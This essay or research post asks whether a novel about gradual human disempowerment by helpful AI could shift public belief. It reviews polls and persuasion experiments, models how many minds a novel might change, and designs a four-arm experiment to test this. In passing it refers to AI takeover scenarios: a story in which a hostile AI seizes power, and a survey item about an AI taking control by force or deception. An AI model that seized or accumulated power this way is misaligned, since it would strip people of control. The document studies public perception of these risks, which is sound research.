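People can understand an idea without believing it, though. *Robot & Frank* gave students a clearer idea of care robots but did not make them more willing to use one. Similarly, a novel might leave readers able to explain gradual disempowerment without thinking it likely. Researchers who asked only whether readers understood the idea would then overestimate how persuasive the novel was.

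Such understanding may also last longer than the worry, since the students' understanding hardly faded in two weeks. Daily news about AI might then revive the worry, but people who have not read the novel see the same news, so it could keep both groups worried without preserving a difference between them. The news would preserve the novel's effect only if the novel's readers noticed or interpreted it differently, for example by seeing a story about an automated benefits office as part of a pattern. No experiment has tested this.

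### Who would read it, and what might they conclude?

Even a random sample of Americans would be mostly wary of AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a priority for the government.

Readers of AI fiction may differ from the general public, but it is unclear how. Climate novels seem to attract people who are already concerned, but people who watch a lot of science fiction are often more favourable to technology than others. AI fiction could therefore attract enthusiasts as well as worriers, so confidence in this prediction is only moderate. Enthusiasts might be a good audience, because in Battiston and colleagues' experiment the pessimistic statement had more influence on people who had started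 with positive views of the technology.

People can also be wary of AI without fearing a gradual loss of influence. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans rated eight concerns about AI on a seven-point scale. They worried most about fake photos and recordings that could manipulate an election, and next about AI-generated calls that could trick people into giving up personal information. They worried less about robots providing healthcare or looking after the elderly. The top two concerns involve somebody using AI to deceive people, while robots taking over care work is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Most readers would therefore start out wary of AI, but not worried about the gradual loss of influence that the story is meant to explain.

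Readers may also take away a different lesson. One might learn to despise neighbours who rely on AI, and another might decide to buy shares in AI companies to be among the owners. Others could conclude that decline is inevitable. Some might like the world in the book, as most of Forster's characters like theirs. That reaction is not necessarily a mistake. Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good for people if the AI really served human interests.

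A novel that speeds up disempowerment for drama runs the same risk as *The Day After Tomorrow*. A story in which people lose all influence in one summer could make gradual disempowerment less believable to readers.

### Showing people who change the outcome

Many people seem worried about AI but doubtful that government will respond, as the march story's audience was about the climate. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither American party could be trusted to handle AI well. Battiston and colleagues offered people a choice of three petitions about AI and automation. About 43% said they intended to sign one, but only around 3% of the sample signed when given the link.

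A story in which citizens win new rules for AI might close a little of that gap. It might also answer a criticism of the theory. The philosopher Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of gradual decline show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include the feedback that makes the risks worse, he says, but leave out the feedback that would limit them, such as campaigns, conflicts and changes in what people think AI means. If he is right, a plot with organised resistance is more realistic as well as easier to write.

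There are three reasons for caution. First, the march story could point to a real climate law, and an invented victory over AI companies may be less believable. Second, good news can reduce demand for more action, and information about that law did reduce it slightly. Third, political messages do not reliably mobilise people on this subject. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, an optimistic statement and a balanced one each reduced the share of people willing to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points.

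The novelist also has to choose when the citizens act. According to the theory, strikes and votes lose their force as institutions stop needing people, so a successful late campaign would misrepresent the danger the novel is meant to explain. An early campaign would fit the theory, but readers would not yet have seen much of what people stand to lose.

### The case for larger effects than climate fiction has had

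People have had less time to form opinions about AI than about the climate. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only 24% knew that chatbots like ChatGPT work by prediction. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% were not sure what they thought of the pace of AI's progress.

Two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this could matter. Participants wrote a short story about their own lives with help from an AI system that used personal details they had supplied. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about being unable to see a medical specialist for 14 months because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the participant's day. Comparison groups either wrote about something unrelated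 or read a ready-made story on the broader subject. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk feels close | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| | A ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |
| | A ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |

An effect of 0.67 on policy attitudes is far larger than any effect in the climate experiments. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. In the science funding experiment, people who knew little about the subject also changed their attitudes more (0.21 compared with unrelated writing) than the others, who hardly changed. If AI is more like satellite security than the climate, a story about it could have an unusually large effect.

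But the two experiments used different questions about policy, which may explain part of the gap. Unfamiliarity can't explain it, because about half of the participants in each experiment knew little about the subject. The events also differed, since a cyberattack is sudden and has a culprit, while cuts to training grants do their harm slowly and out of sight. Gradual disempowerment is unfamiliar, like the satellites, but slow, like the cuts to training grants, and the story about grants had little effect on attitudes. A novel also can't be about each reader's own job and family.

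Partisanship is another possible reason to expect more. In a poll around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was much wider in AP-NORC's September poll (76% and 54%), so views on AI do differ by party, and the difference may be growing. Democrats and Republicans still agreed in September about keeping AI under human control, the issue closest to gradual disempowerment.

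However, low partisanship may help less than it seems to, since party loyalty does not appear to be the reason climate messages have small effects. Readers' unfamiliarity with gradual AI disempowerment is a better reason to expect larger effects.

### The case for smaller effects

If nearly two thirds of people already think AI is developing too fast, a story has fewer people left to convince. But a person can think so without being at the top of a scale of worry, so a story has more room to raise concern than *The Age of Stupid* had with its audience. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found an average concern of 4.45 out of 7 in early 2025. Concern may have risen since, but that average left plenty of room for an increase. Belief in gradual disempowerment probably has even more room to increase.

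Everyday use of AI might also undo a story's effect. A reader who puts down the novel and asks a chatbot to plan dinner gets a useful answer, and nothing bad happens. Readers of climate fiction have no equivalent experience, because climate change doesn't help them with everyday tasks. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who use AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four use chatbots daily.

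So far, though, the public has not been reassured. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. These are national trends, so they can't show whether the same people changed in both ways. Using AI might calm some people while news about jobs alarms everyone. Helpful AI is also part of the plot of gradual disempowerment, so a good novel could make readers see their own use of AI as a small part of the story, and daily use would then remind them of it.

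Gradual disempowerment has no flood or drought to show, which is a more serious difficulty because climate novels and films rely heavily on such scenes. But the evidence that stories need them is weak, since the two climate short stories had similar effects and only one of them showed a drought. The example of the 14-month wait for a specialist shows the day one person runs into an otherwise invisible institutional decline, and it made the problem feel much closer. A writer could do the same with a man who appeals the loss of his disability benefit and discovers that no human can change the decision.

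That experiment also shows the limit of this technique, since people who felt much closer to the problem barely changed their views on policy. And a single scene shows only one loss. Readers would still have to believe that thousands of such losses add up and become permanent, which is harder to show in a story than to state.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Gradual disempowerment involves both job losses and a permanent loss of control. A novel that begins with a lost job may hold readers' attention best, but they may remember it as a novel about unemployment, which already worried seven in ten Americans in the Quinnipiac poll.

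These considerations suggest that fiction about gradual disempowerment would have an immediate effect on general worry of about 0.1 to 0.3, much like that of climate stories, and that less than half of it would remain after a month. Belief in gradual disempowerment could change more than worry does, or not at all.

### From readers to changed minds: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the range of effect sizes. Suppose 100,000 people buy a novel about gradual disempowerment and 60,000 finish it. Of those who finish, 60% (36,000) would have called gradual loss of influence a serious risk without reading the novel. A changed mind means one more reader who calls the risk serious because of the novel.

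If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 raises the share from 60% to 67.5%, or about 4,500 more readers. The next table shows how many of these readers would still hold their new view a month later.

| Effect remaining after a month | Share who call the risk serious | Changed minds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 61.9% | about 1,150 |
| 0.1 | 63.8% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2 | 67.5% | about 4,500 |

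With half of the effect left, the novel has changed the minds of about 2,300 people, or fewer than one in 100,000 American adults. The 2,300 is a net figure, so it could also result from 3,000 readers being convinced and 700 being put off.

The size of the audience can matter more than the size of the effect. A television drama with ten million viewers with the same starting opinions would change about 190,000 minds with an effect of only 0.05. A novel is unlikely to match that through ordinary readers alone, but it could still matter if one reader held unusual power.

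### An experiment that could test the predictions

A good test would randomly assign people to one of four texts:

- a story in which people slowly lose influence to helpful AI systems
- a story in which a hostile AI seizes power
- a factual text that makes the same claims as the gradual-loss story
- an unrelated story

One professional author should write all three stories, at the same length and with equally likeable characters. Ideally the study would use several stories of each kind, because a result from a single text might depend on a quirk of its plot. The hostile-AI story shows whether any frightening story about AI has the same effect. The factual text shows whether the plot adds anything to the effect of the claims.

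The questions need to separate outcomes that are easy to combine, such as extinction and disempowerment. Hou and colleagues provide a good starting point, because they asked separately about losing control of AI, about the replacement of workers and about AI's overall effect on society. The new experiment would have to divide loss of control further:

- General worry: how worried are you about AI?
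- Gradual loss: how likely is it that people will have much less say over the economy and government in thirty years, without any AI having attacked anyone?
- Sudden takeover: how likely is it that an AI system will seize power by force or deception?
- Who loses: if people do lose influence, will it be everyone, or everyone except a few owners?
- Understanding: in your own words, how could people lose influence to AI?

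An open-ended question about the story's lesson would catch unintended conclusions that rating scales miss. All participants should answer the main questions at least a week before reading, right afterwards, and again a month later. The last survey should look unrelated to the study, like the disguised follow-up survey for the march story.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, each group needs about:

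*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

For *d* = 0.1, this comes to 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or 1,568 people per group, so a reasonable target is 1,600 per group answering the final survey. If a quarter of participants drop out during the month, the researchers must recruit about 2,130 per group, or 8,500 altogether. They should also declare one main comparison in advance. The obvious choice is to compare belief in gradual loss after a month between readers of the gradual-loss story and readers of the unrelated story.

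| Result after a month | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the gradual-loss story and the factual text raise belief in gradual loss, by the same amount | The claims persuade people, and the plot adds little |
| The gradual-loss story raises it more than the factual text does | The story itself persuades people |
| Both AI stories raise it equally | Any alarming story about AI has this effect |
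| General worry rises, but belief in gradual loss does not | Readers felt the alarm without accepting the argument |
| All the differences are close to zero | A single short story has no lasting effect above about 0.1 |

To test the prediction about collective action as well, the researchers could double the gradual-loss group to 3,200 and randomly assign half to an ending in which citizens win a say over how their government uses AI and half to an ending in which nobody tries. They could then invite everyone to sign a real petition at the end of the first session. Because so few people sign petitions, this part of the test would be much less sensitive than the questions about belief. If 3% signed after one ending, as in Battiston and colleagues' study, groups of 1,600 would reliably reveal a difference only if about 5% signed after the other.
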